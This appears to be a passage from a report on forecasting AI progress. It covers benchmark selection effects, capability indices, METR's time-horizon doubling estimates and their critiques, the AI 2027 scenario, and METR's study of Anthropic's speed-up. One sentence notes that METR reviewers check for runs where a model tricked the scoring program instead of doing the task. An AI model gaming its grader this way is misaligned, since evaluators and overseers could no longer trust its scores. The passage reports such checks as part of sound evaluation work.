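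A forecaster should treat these three causes differently. Failures that come from selection may disappear on a second run. Fixing the definition of success in advance counters the AI effect, just as it remedies the dispute over AGI. Uneven development is a real obstacle, so the forecaster needs a separate trend for each lagging ability.

### Weaknesses that remain on a second look

Researchers who build tests from questions that models fail can reply that engineers look for faults in the same way. Crash tests are useful even though their conditions aren't chosen to represent ordinary driving. This defense depends on the failures being real, and several visual tests from 2026 suggest that many are.

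*HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that eight models each tried 2,876 visual questions three times, and that no model ever answered 461 of them (16%) correctly. With even a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, only about 14 questions would have remained unsolved after 24 attempts. Some of the 461 may have wrong answer keys, but they were concentrated in particular skills, which would be strange if mislabelling were the main cause. Among counting questions, 62% were never solved by any model.

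Models also tend to fail in the same way. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures from 24 models by cause. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Misperceiving the picture accounted for 53% of all failures and faulty abstract reasoning for only 5%.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reports the largest difference between people and models. Its 85 questions require a viewer to look over a picture repeatedly, for example to count connected shapes or follow a path. Three people averaged 96.1%, and the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. These models came out before GPT-6, so the score may already be out of date.

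Most of the models that Kelly and colleagues tested came out after the questions were finished, so their mistakes can't be the result of choosing questions that those models failed. They still failed close variants of questions they could answer, a mild version of the distribution shift that lowered the scores of image classifiers. But models can also overcome a real weakness quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a consistency score of 74% on the visual questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90% in tests published in November.

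### One scale for old and new tests

A forecaster who wants a long trend line has to connect tests that were useful at different times. Early models score near zero on new benchmarks, and recent models score near 100% on old ones. A capability index solves this by using many benchmark results to place models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

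score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope α is large when the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

Two benchmarks can be linked if some models have taken both. Suppose α is 1 for two tests, and model A scores 88% on the old one and 12% on the new one. By the formula, A is 2 units above the old test's difficulty and 2 units below the new one's, so the tests are 4 units apart. If model B scores 50% on the new test, it is 2 units more capable than A. That difference raises the score by 38 points on the new test, from 12% to 50%, but would raise it by only 10 points on the old test, from 88% to 98%.

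Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula doesn't include dates, but the capability of the best models rose in nearly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

They extended this line into the future, acknowledging that the extrapolation was naive. It reaches about 4.4 units in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They then converted the forecast into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecast time horizon is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

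The conversion magnifies small errors, because each unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40. Ho and colleagues give the expected three-year gain as 1.65 units in one place and 1.8 in another, a difference that changes the time horizon by a factor of 1.7. Uncertainty in the yearly rate would by itself produce an interval about as wide as the published one, so the published interval seems to leave out errors in the conversion and the possibility that the trend will bend. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't model what drives progress and that progress could slow.

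Tests built from questions that models fail can distort an index. At α = 1, a change in score from 1% to 3% counts about as much as one from 50% to 75%, so when every model scores near zero, a few lucky answers can noticeably change the estimated difficulty. Similarly, Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high because few models have done well on them yet. If a test's creators also chose questions that current models fail, those models will look weaker than they are, and the next generation will seem to have improved more than it did.

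Like the total score in *A Definition of AGI*, an index also hides uneven abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra by eight points on Humanity's Last Exam, but its consistency score on Humanity's First Exam was only 50%, against Astra's 83%. An index has to rank one above the other despite these mixed results. Even when the ranking is clear, the size of the gap between models may be uncertain. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the index on a different scale. It gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 (range 147 to 156) and Claude Opus 4.7, released eight months later, a score of 156.3 (range 153 to 164).

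### An audit of the evidence

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, August 2026) examined whether public records could support forecasts with specific dates. Costa had planned to forecast AI milestones from training compute but found too little usable data. Of the 62 AI systems in the audit, only seven had both an estimate of their training compute and a time horizon measured by METR. Companies had mostly stopped disclosing enough to estimate the compute behind their closed models, and METR had not measured any of the open models in the sample.

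The evidence also depends heavily on METR's time-horizon project, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). If the project's tasks are unrepresentative, all 52 results could be wrong in the same direction, so they can't confirm one another as independent studies would. The percentage applies only to Costa's sample. Costa chose the systems partly for a study of compute and time horizons, so a broader collection would probably depend less on METR.

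Costa also checked what happens when researchers replace a test with a new version, using seven systems that had results on both versions of METR's test. Ten doublings of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about twelve on the new one, so the same models appeared to improve 20% faster on the new version (95% interval 2% to 39%).

In raw percentages, differences between models were about 31% larger on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, its easier predecessor. On the S-curve scale that Ho and colleagues use, the differences were almost the same size on both tests. This supports their choice of formula, but only weakly, because just six models had scores on both. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 such models.

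The shortage of compute data doesn't affect the main trend found by Ho and colleagues, because their index uses only benchmark scores. The index also links tests through far more models than Costa's two comparisons do. The conversion into weeks is less secure because it relies on METR's measurements alone. Costa argues that anyone who publishes a date should state which version of each test it relies on and how they joined the results, but doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible.

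## The length of software tasks that AI can finish

Most of the results in Costa's audit came from one project, METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do. The trend line from these measurements is probably the best known in AI forecasting, and one of the few with no built-in upper limit.

### From a set of tasks to a trend line

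METR starts with a set of tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person less than a minute and the longest about 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

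METR next has each model attempt every task six times, usually with the same instructions and tools that people had. Reviewers look for runs where the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task. The time the model takes doesn't affect its horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon can do tasks that take a person two hours, and it is typically several times faster when it succeeds.

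For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the logarithm of the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here, α reflects the model's overall ability, and β is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is zero at that point, so log₂ t equals α/β. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 80%, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

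GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points determine a curve of success rate against task length, which gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of success on ten-minute tasks and 27% on eight-hour ones. The percentages are averages over tasks of very uneven difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

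The 80% horizon adds less information than it seems to. METR (2026) warned in January that it is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because a curve with two parameters can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a new model does better on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it does as well on short tasks as before. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. GPT-5's curve would put that model's 99% horizon at about half a minute, but METR would need many more very short tasks to check that.

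The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons. The method therefore doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially.

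### Three estimates of the doubling time

METR has published three main estimates, each with a shorter doubling time than the last.

| Published | Tasks | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | Leading models from 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | 228, with more long ones | Leading models since 2023 | 131 days |
| November 2026 | A new set with much longer tasks | Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 months (about 110 days) |

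Between the first two estimates, METR changed both the tasks and the period covered. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives enough detail to separate the effects. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019, which METR rounds to seven months, and 165 days for models since 2023. On the new tasks, it was 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161. METR did not run the oldest models on the new tasks. When it combined their old results with the new results for later models, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days.

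The new tasks made the line steeper because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to more than three and a half hours. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. But progress had also sped up on the old tasks, where the doubling time was 109 days for models since 2024.

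METR published its third estimate in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the 3.6-month figure and for the finding that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Huxiu's figure for Astra was only 12 hours, presumably because it came from different tasks.

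There is only weak evidence that growth is superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, even though the doubling time has shrunk from seven months to less than four. When METR compared curves in March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, in which doubling times shrink. Its January update gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, shorter than the 110 days METR found in November. A single change of pace around 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, would explain the figures about as well as continuous acceleration.

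### From twelve hours to a working month

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A forecaster might ask when the horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours. That is about 13.9 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 3.8 times.

The table gives the date for each of METR's doubling times. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the last two columns repeat the calculation starting from each end of that interval.

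| Doubling time | Starting at 12 hours | Starting at 66 hours | Starting at 5.3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2026 | End of 2028 |
| 131 days | Mid-2027 | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2027 |
| 3.6 months | Spring 2027 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2027 |

The interval spans 3.6 doublings, almost as many as it takes to get from 12 hours to a month, so uncertainty about where the line starts matters even more here than the choice of doubling time. Rounding also matters a little. Using 196 days instead of seven months would move the first date from April 2028 to February 2028.

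All three dates in the 66-hour column have passed, and METR's November figure of about a working week suggests that this starting point was too high. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about 1.7 times in the seven months between Opus 4.6 and Astra, or once every four months. From 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon needs only two more doublings to reach a month, and the three rates now give dates of November, June and April 2027. These dates are closer together than before mainly because fewer doublings remain.

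These dates are for a 50% success rate. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about two and a half doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If that ratio stays the same, the dates for 80% success are nine months later at the fastest rate and 17 months later at the slowest.

### Forecasts that were too slow, and one that was too fast

METR's first trend line soon proved too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model on METR's tasks in early 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. If horizons had doubled every seven months, the best model a year later would have reached about three hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was four times that, and the lower bound of its interval was above five hours.

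People who expected a sudden jump in 2025 made the opposite mistake. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps. The horizon passed eight hours by February 2026.

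A forecast by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra shows how such predictions are made and how quickly they can go out of date. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

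Seven weeks later, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra did not rely much on the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, because its interval was so wide, and found the results on individual tasks more convincing. METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at that pace, and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

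The two forecasts roughly match two trend lines. If task length starts at five hours in November 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 18 hours at the end of 2026, a little below Cotra's January median. Doubling every 131 days gives 42 hours, and doubling every 89 days, METR's estimate for models since 2024, gives about 115. METR had not published either of the shorter doubling times for the new tasks when Cotra made the January forecast.

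METR's November result, a 40-hour working week, falls between the January and March forecasts. It is well above the January median and at the top of the range Cotra then thought likely, but less than half of 100 hours. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months even at the fastest of METR's three main rates. Unless the models released since Astra are much better, the March guess will turn out too high.

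### A curve that levels off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data did not support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its turning point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential.

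The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes on those tasks. That is half the simple logistic curve's ceiling, so the curve should level off somewhere above three hours. When the paper appeared, Opus 4.5 had already reached nearly five hours on the same tasks, though with a very wide interval. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within days, and Astra reached a working week the same year. The curve had leveled off too early, the same error that Sandberg and colleagues had found in older forecasts.

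The small fitting error is also less impressive than it looks, because Ge and colleagues measured it in squared minutes. A 10% error on a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, or 324 when squared, while a 100% error on GPT-4's 5-minute horizon is only 5 minutes, or 25 when squared. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on how well each curve fits the newest few models. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a given percentage error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues note that the two curves are not directly comparable.

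They also proposed a second model, which splits a system's ability into two parts:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

In this equation, h is the time horizon, b is the quality of the basic language model and r is the quality of its trained reasoning. Both b and r follow logistic curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for b and June 2026 for r. On this account, the time horizon kept growing exponentially through 2025 only because trained reasoning began to add gains as those from the basic models slowed.

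Suppose a field makes three discoveries, two years apart, and each multiplies the horizon by ten as it matures. The horizon doubles about every seven months for six years, then stops growing. In the fifth year, a forecaster sees a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, with no sign that growth will soon stop. METR's trend line leaves out the discoveries, so extending it means assuming that new ones will come soon enough to sustain the trend.

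Only a few months have passed since June 2026, so it is too early to rule out this second model. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are.

METR objects that early data can't show where a logistic curve will level off, but the same data can't confirm that growth is exponential either. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable curves to METR's January data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar values for the past but very different forecasts.

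### Whether every doubling is equally hard

Each doubling covers the same distance on METR's chart, whether from 3 minutes to 6 or from 10 hours to 20. The chart is a fair picture of progress only if a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption, which is built into METR's formula, on METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve.

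The tasks' difficulty for the models rose roughly in a straight line over most of the range of human completion times but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. The flexible curve also predicted results better on tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had held back from the fit.

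This changes the estimates most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly those from around the time of GPT-4. The old and new curves are almost the same for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth. They also gave each model an ability score that isn't expressed in hours, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's line may therefore measure general ability at such tasks better than it measures the exact length of task a model can do.

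Forecasters have more reason to worry about tasks longer than those METR has measured, because difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If tasks of 40 and 160 hours turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a model that mastered the first would soon master the second. The horizon would then double twice almost at once, which would otherwise take about seven months at METR's latest rate. If difficulty rose more steeply instead, progress would appear to stall even while the models improved as quickly as before.

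### Errors in the human times

The human times are less certain than they appear on the chart. METR had about four people attempt a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more.

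One reason is that METR averages only successful attempts. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after eight, METR counts it as a three-hour task, although the other two would probably have needed much longer. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler also tested what would happen if all the times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another. That moved the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.

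The doubling time hardly changes because such errors affect old and new models alike. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the trend line moves up without becoming steeper. An error by a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the forecast date of a one-month horizon by only about four months at METR's latest rate and eight months at its original one.

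An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If the people who did the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the short ones, correcting for this would double the horizons of the newest models but leave GPT-4's unchanged. In METR's January estimates, the horizon doubled about six and a half times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The correction would add one more doubling, making growth about 15% faster than METR reported.

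### Running out of long tasks

A model's 50% horizon is easiest to measure when it succeeds at some tasks and fails at others of similar length. By 2026 the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so their horizons depended on a few very long ones. METR's January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other 26 times were estimates.

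Because there were so few long tasks, details of the analysis that had once been harmless began to affect the results. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November set was meant to raise this limit.

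Making longer tasks is slow and expensive. METR would have to pay for four months of skilled work to time four people on a one-month task, and more if some of them failed. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, most teams won't have time to design, test and time a good set of month-long tasks before the horizon passes one month.

Cotra doubts that the measure will still make sense at that length. A person who spends an hour debugging a program has to keep the whole problem in mind, and several people can't easily share the work. But a team can usually split a month-long project into parts, write down how they fit together and work on them at the same time. METR already excludes tasks that are just many short ones in a row. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most month-long software projects are partly like this, very few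 truly month-long tasks exist.

If any large project could be divided into short tasks, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete a project of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing the pieces. The horizon would then stop limiting what AI can build soon after it reached two weeks, and the date it reached one month would hardly matter. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to see the whole might itself take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so it may work for a surprisingly large share of software projects.

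### Tasks that need judgement

METR's original tasks are tidier than most real work, because each is self-contained and has a result that a program can score. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers with no prior knowledge of the project, so an employee who knows the code well might finish the same job much faster. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the overall quality of their work instead of relying on automatic tests.

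The November report includes tasks that need judgement and are relevant to whether AI could automate AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of them. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

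Models are improving at such work too. METR rated newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar was lower than what METR would need in practice.

Two verbal grades a year apart show the direction of progress, but they have no unit, so they can't provide a doubling time. Nobody knows how much better than "borderline" a design has to be before a research team would use it. To forecast this kind of work, one has to use the trend from verifiable tasks and make an assumption about the gap between those tasks and this work.

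One could assume that judgement follows the same trend with a delay. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though the lengths of the horizons differed widely, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of work is a hundred times shorter than for METR's software tasks but doubles just as fast, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years at 3.6 months per doubling.

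The gap will grow if the horizon for verifiable tasks doubles faster than the horizon for judgement. Suppose the first doubles every 3.6 months and the second every 7 months. In two years the first would grow about 100-fold and the second about 11-fold, so a 100-fold gap would become more than 900-fold. There is some reason to expect this, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work that no program can check, such as choosing a new direction for research.

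Both calculations measure the difficulty of this work by how long it takes people, which may not be a sensible measure. A philosopher might need only ten minutes to judge a short argument, but a model that can finish a week of programming may still do it worse, because something other than length makes the task hard. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR on questions about videos, where the time people needed was also a poor predictor of whether models would succeed. In such fields, a longer time horizon is weak evidence of what a model can do.

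People still disagree about how much of the progress on verifiable tasks carries over to other tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, but people disagree about how to interpret the difference. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will spread slowly, like other technologies, welcomed METR's new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

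Matt Putz, who worked on METR's report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, partly for practical reasons. In principle, METR can run a model about a thousand times in a day on its automatically scored tasks. But when a task needs judgement, someone has to read every answer, and a trend over several years is only meaningful if the readers keep applying the same standard.

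## The AI 2027 forecast and the gaps between tests and work

METR's trend line describes tasks that a program can score. To predict when AI will do a whole job, a forecaster has to add time for everything these tasks leave out. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors used this approach in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might take over AI research during 2027 and soon become far more capable than people.

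The dates came from a forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would exist, meaning an AI that can do all the programming in AI research as well as the best engineers, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic made the forecast in two ways. One extended the trend in time horizons, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) had introduced a month earlier. The other is called "benchmarks and gaps".

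### A test, plus time for each gap

Lifland and Jurkovic's method starts with RE-Bench, a test that is close to the job. Kinniment, Lajko and colleagues at METR built it from seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering, such as making a program run faster on a chip. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They made some progress in 82% of them and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%, so it was still possible to score higher than a typical expert.

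Lifland thought there was about an even chance that AI would saturate RE-Bench by the end of 2025, based on the trend in RE-Bench scores and how quickly AI had saturated earlier benchmarks. But an AI that did so would not yet be a superhuman coder, because the benchmark's problems take hours instead of weeks, involve little existing code, and have a score that shows whether an idea worked. Lifland and Jurkovic treated each of these differences from real work as a gap and estimated how long the field would need to close it at the pace of 2024. The table gives Lifland's median estimates.

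| Gap | What AI still has to learn or achieve | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Projects that take people about a month | 18 |
| Large codebases | Changes to programs with hundreds of thousands of lines | 3 |
| Weak feedback | Work from vague instructions, without tests to check it | 6 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects whose code has to work together | 1.4 |
| Specialisation | Skills that only leading AI companies need | 1.7 |
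| Cost and speed | Enough fast, cheap copies to far outnumber human engineers | 6.9 |
| Everything else | Difficulties that nobody had listed | 5.5 |
| **Total** | | **42.5** |

Counting 42.5 months from the end of 2025 gives mid-2029. Lifland's published median for this method was earlier, 2028, because the model also assumed that AI would speed up research while the gaps were closing. If research went 1.5 times as fast on average, for example, the 42.5 months would shrink to about 28, and the date would be spring 2028.

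Adding up the medians underestimates the total time, because the possible delays are much longer than the possible time saved. Lifland's 80% range for the length gap ran from 2 months to 12 years, so the gap could close 16 months sooner than the median or more than ten years later.

Some critics doubted that the pace of progress on benchmarks predicts much about the pace on the gaps. They argued that developers improve what they can measure, and nobody can measure most of the gaps well, so progress on them should be slower. Others pointed out that RE-Bench tests engineering, not the invention of new concepts. If AGI needs new concepts, automating the engineering may speed up only the less important part of the research. Lifland replied that engineering and inventing concepts are hard to separate, but agreed that the method is weaker if most progress comes from new paradigms.

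### Six gaps and a forgotten one

Suppose AI has six known gaps and each takes six months to close. If researchers can start on one only after closing the previous one, they need three years. If they can work on all six at once, they need six months. Now suppose the forecaster forgot a seventh gap that takes a year.

| Order of work | Six known gaps | With the forgotten gap |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 36 months | 48 months |
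| All at once | 6 months | 12 months |

Including the omitted gap lengthens the longer forecast by a third and doubles the shorter one. When work on all the gaps happens at once, the total time depends only on the gap that takes longest to close, which may be the one missing from the list.

Uncertainty also affects the parallel forecast more than the sequential one. Suppose each gap takes six months on average but has the same chance of closing every month. The expected total in sequence is still 36 months, but the expected wait for all six in parallel is 14.7 months instead of six, because at least one gap will probably be slow to close.

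Lifland and Jurkovic added their gaps in sequence and defined most of them cumulatively, so an AI closes the feedback gap only if it can work without tests on projects that are already long and complex. In principle this avoids counting the same work twice, but the forecaster has to guess how much of one problem will remain after researchers solve another, and no data existed on that.

The allowance for unlisted difficulties was 13% of the total, which would have been far too small for driverless cars. Software faults are usually quicker to find and fix, so the allowance for software can reasonably be smaller than for cars, but the method doesn't show how much smaller.

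### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The time-horizon method started from a horizon of about 15 minutes at 80% reliability in early 2025 and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. It also gave substantial weight to superexponential growth. In the version that attracted the most criticism, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

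T · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, this approaches but never exceeds 10T. When T is 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The next table compares this curve with ordinary exponential growth, starting from 15 minutes.

| Target horizon | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
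| One working year | 13.0 | 58 months | 34 months |
| A thousand working years | 22.9 | 103 months | 41 months |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal argued in a long critique of these models that the forecasters had given little justification for this curve, that the curve didn't match METR's past data, and that the forecast hardly depended on what AI could currently do.

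The formula supports the last two complaints. Run backwards, it implies that the horizon took nearly eight years to grow from GPT-2's two seconds to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, but the two models came out six years apart. And if the horizon in early 2025 had been one second instead of 15 minutes, the exponential forecast for a one-month horizon would move 44 months later, while the superexponential forecast would move only 11 months later. The superexponential forecast would therefore still have the horizon growing from one second to one month in about three years.

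Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model, but defended the general shape of the curve. He argued that an AI that can do everything people can do has no longest task, so its horizon is infinite. If such an AI arrives, the horizon must go to infinity by that date, which steady doubling cannot do. He also argued that later doublings may need fewer new skills, since a person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one.

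This is a good argument that growth will become superexponential at some point, if AI reaches that level at all. It doesn't show that the change had begun by 2025, or that each doubling should take 10% less time. On the forecast's curve, the doubling time would have fallen to about 2.5 months by November 2026, with an average of about 3 months over the previous year. METR's estimate for recent models was 3.6 months, so growth had sped up, but less than the curve implied.

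### Dates that moved later and then earlier

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's own median date for AGI was 2028, a year later than in the scenario. By November 2025 it was about 2030. At the end of that year, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced its model with one that put the full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because the new model assumed a smaller speed-up from partly automated research.

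The dates then moved earlier again. By August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave an even chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This milestone is harder than a superhuman coder, and Lifland and colleagues define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI systems that do research than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. On 10 November, all of them wrote that they expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

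They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
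| Keep only runs of their full model that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use data from one company, Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment of Anthropic the biggest single influence on their forecasts. They use it to estimate that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

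They also tried fitting a second point, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which made their full model's dates later. Very different trends can fit the same two points. If the speed-up keeps rising by 0.5 every six months, it will be 2.7 in November 2027. If the part above 1 keeps growing 3.5-fold every six months, as it did from 0.2 to 0.7, the speed-up will be 9.6 by then.

### Progress at Anthropic

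Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study of Anthropic that a small METR team carried out from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

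METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

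Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration, or the company's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

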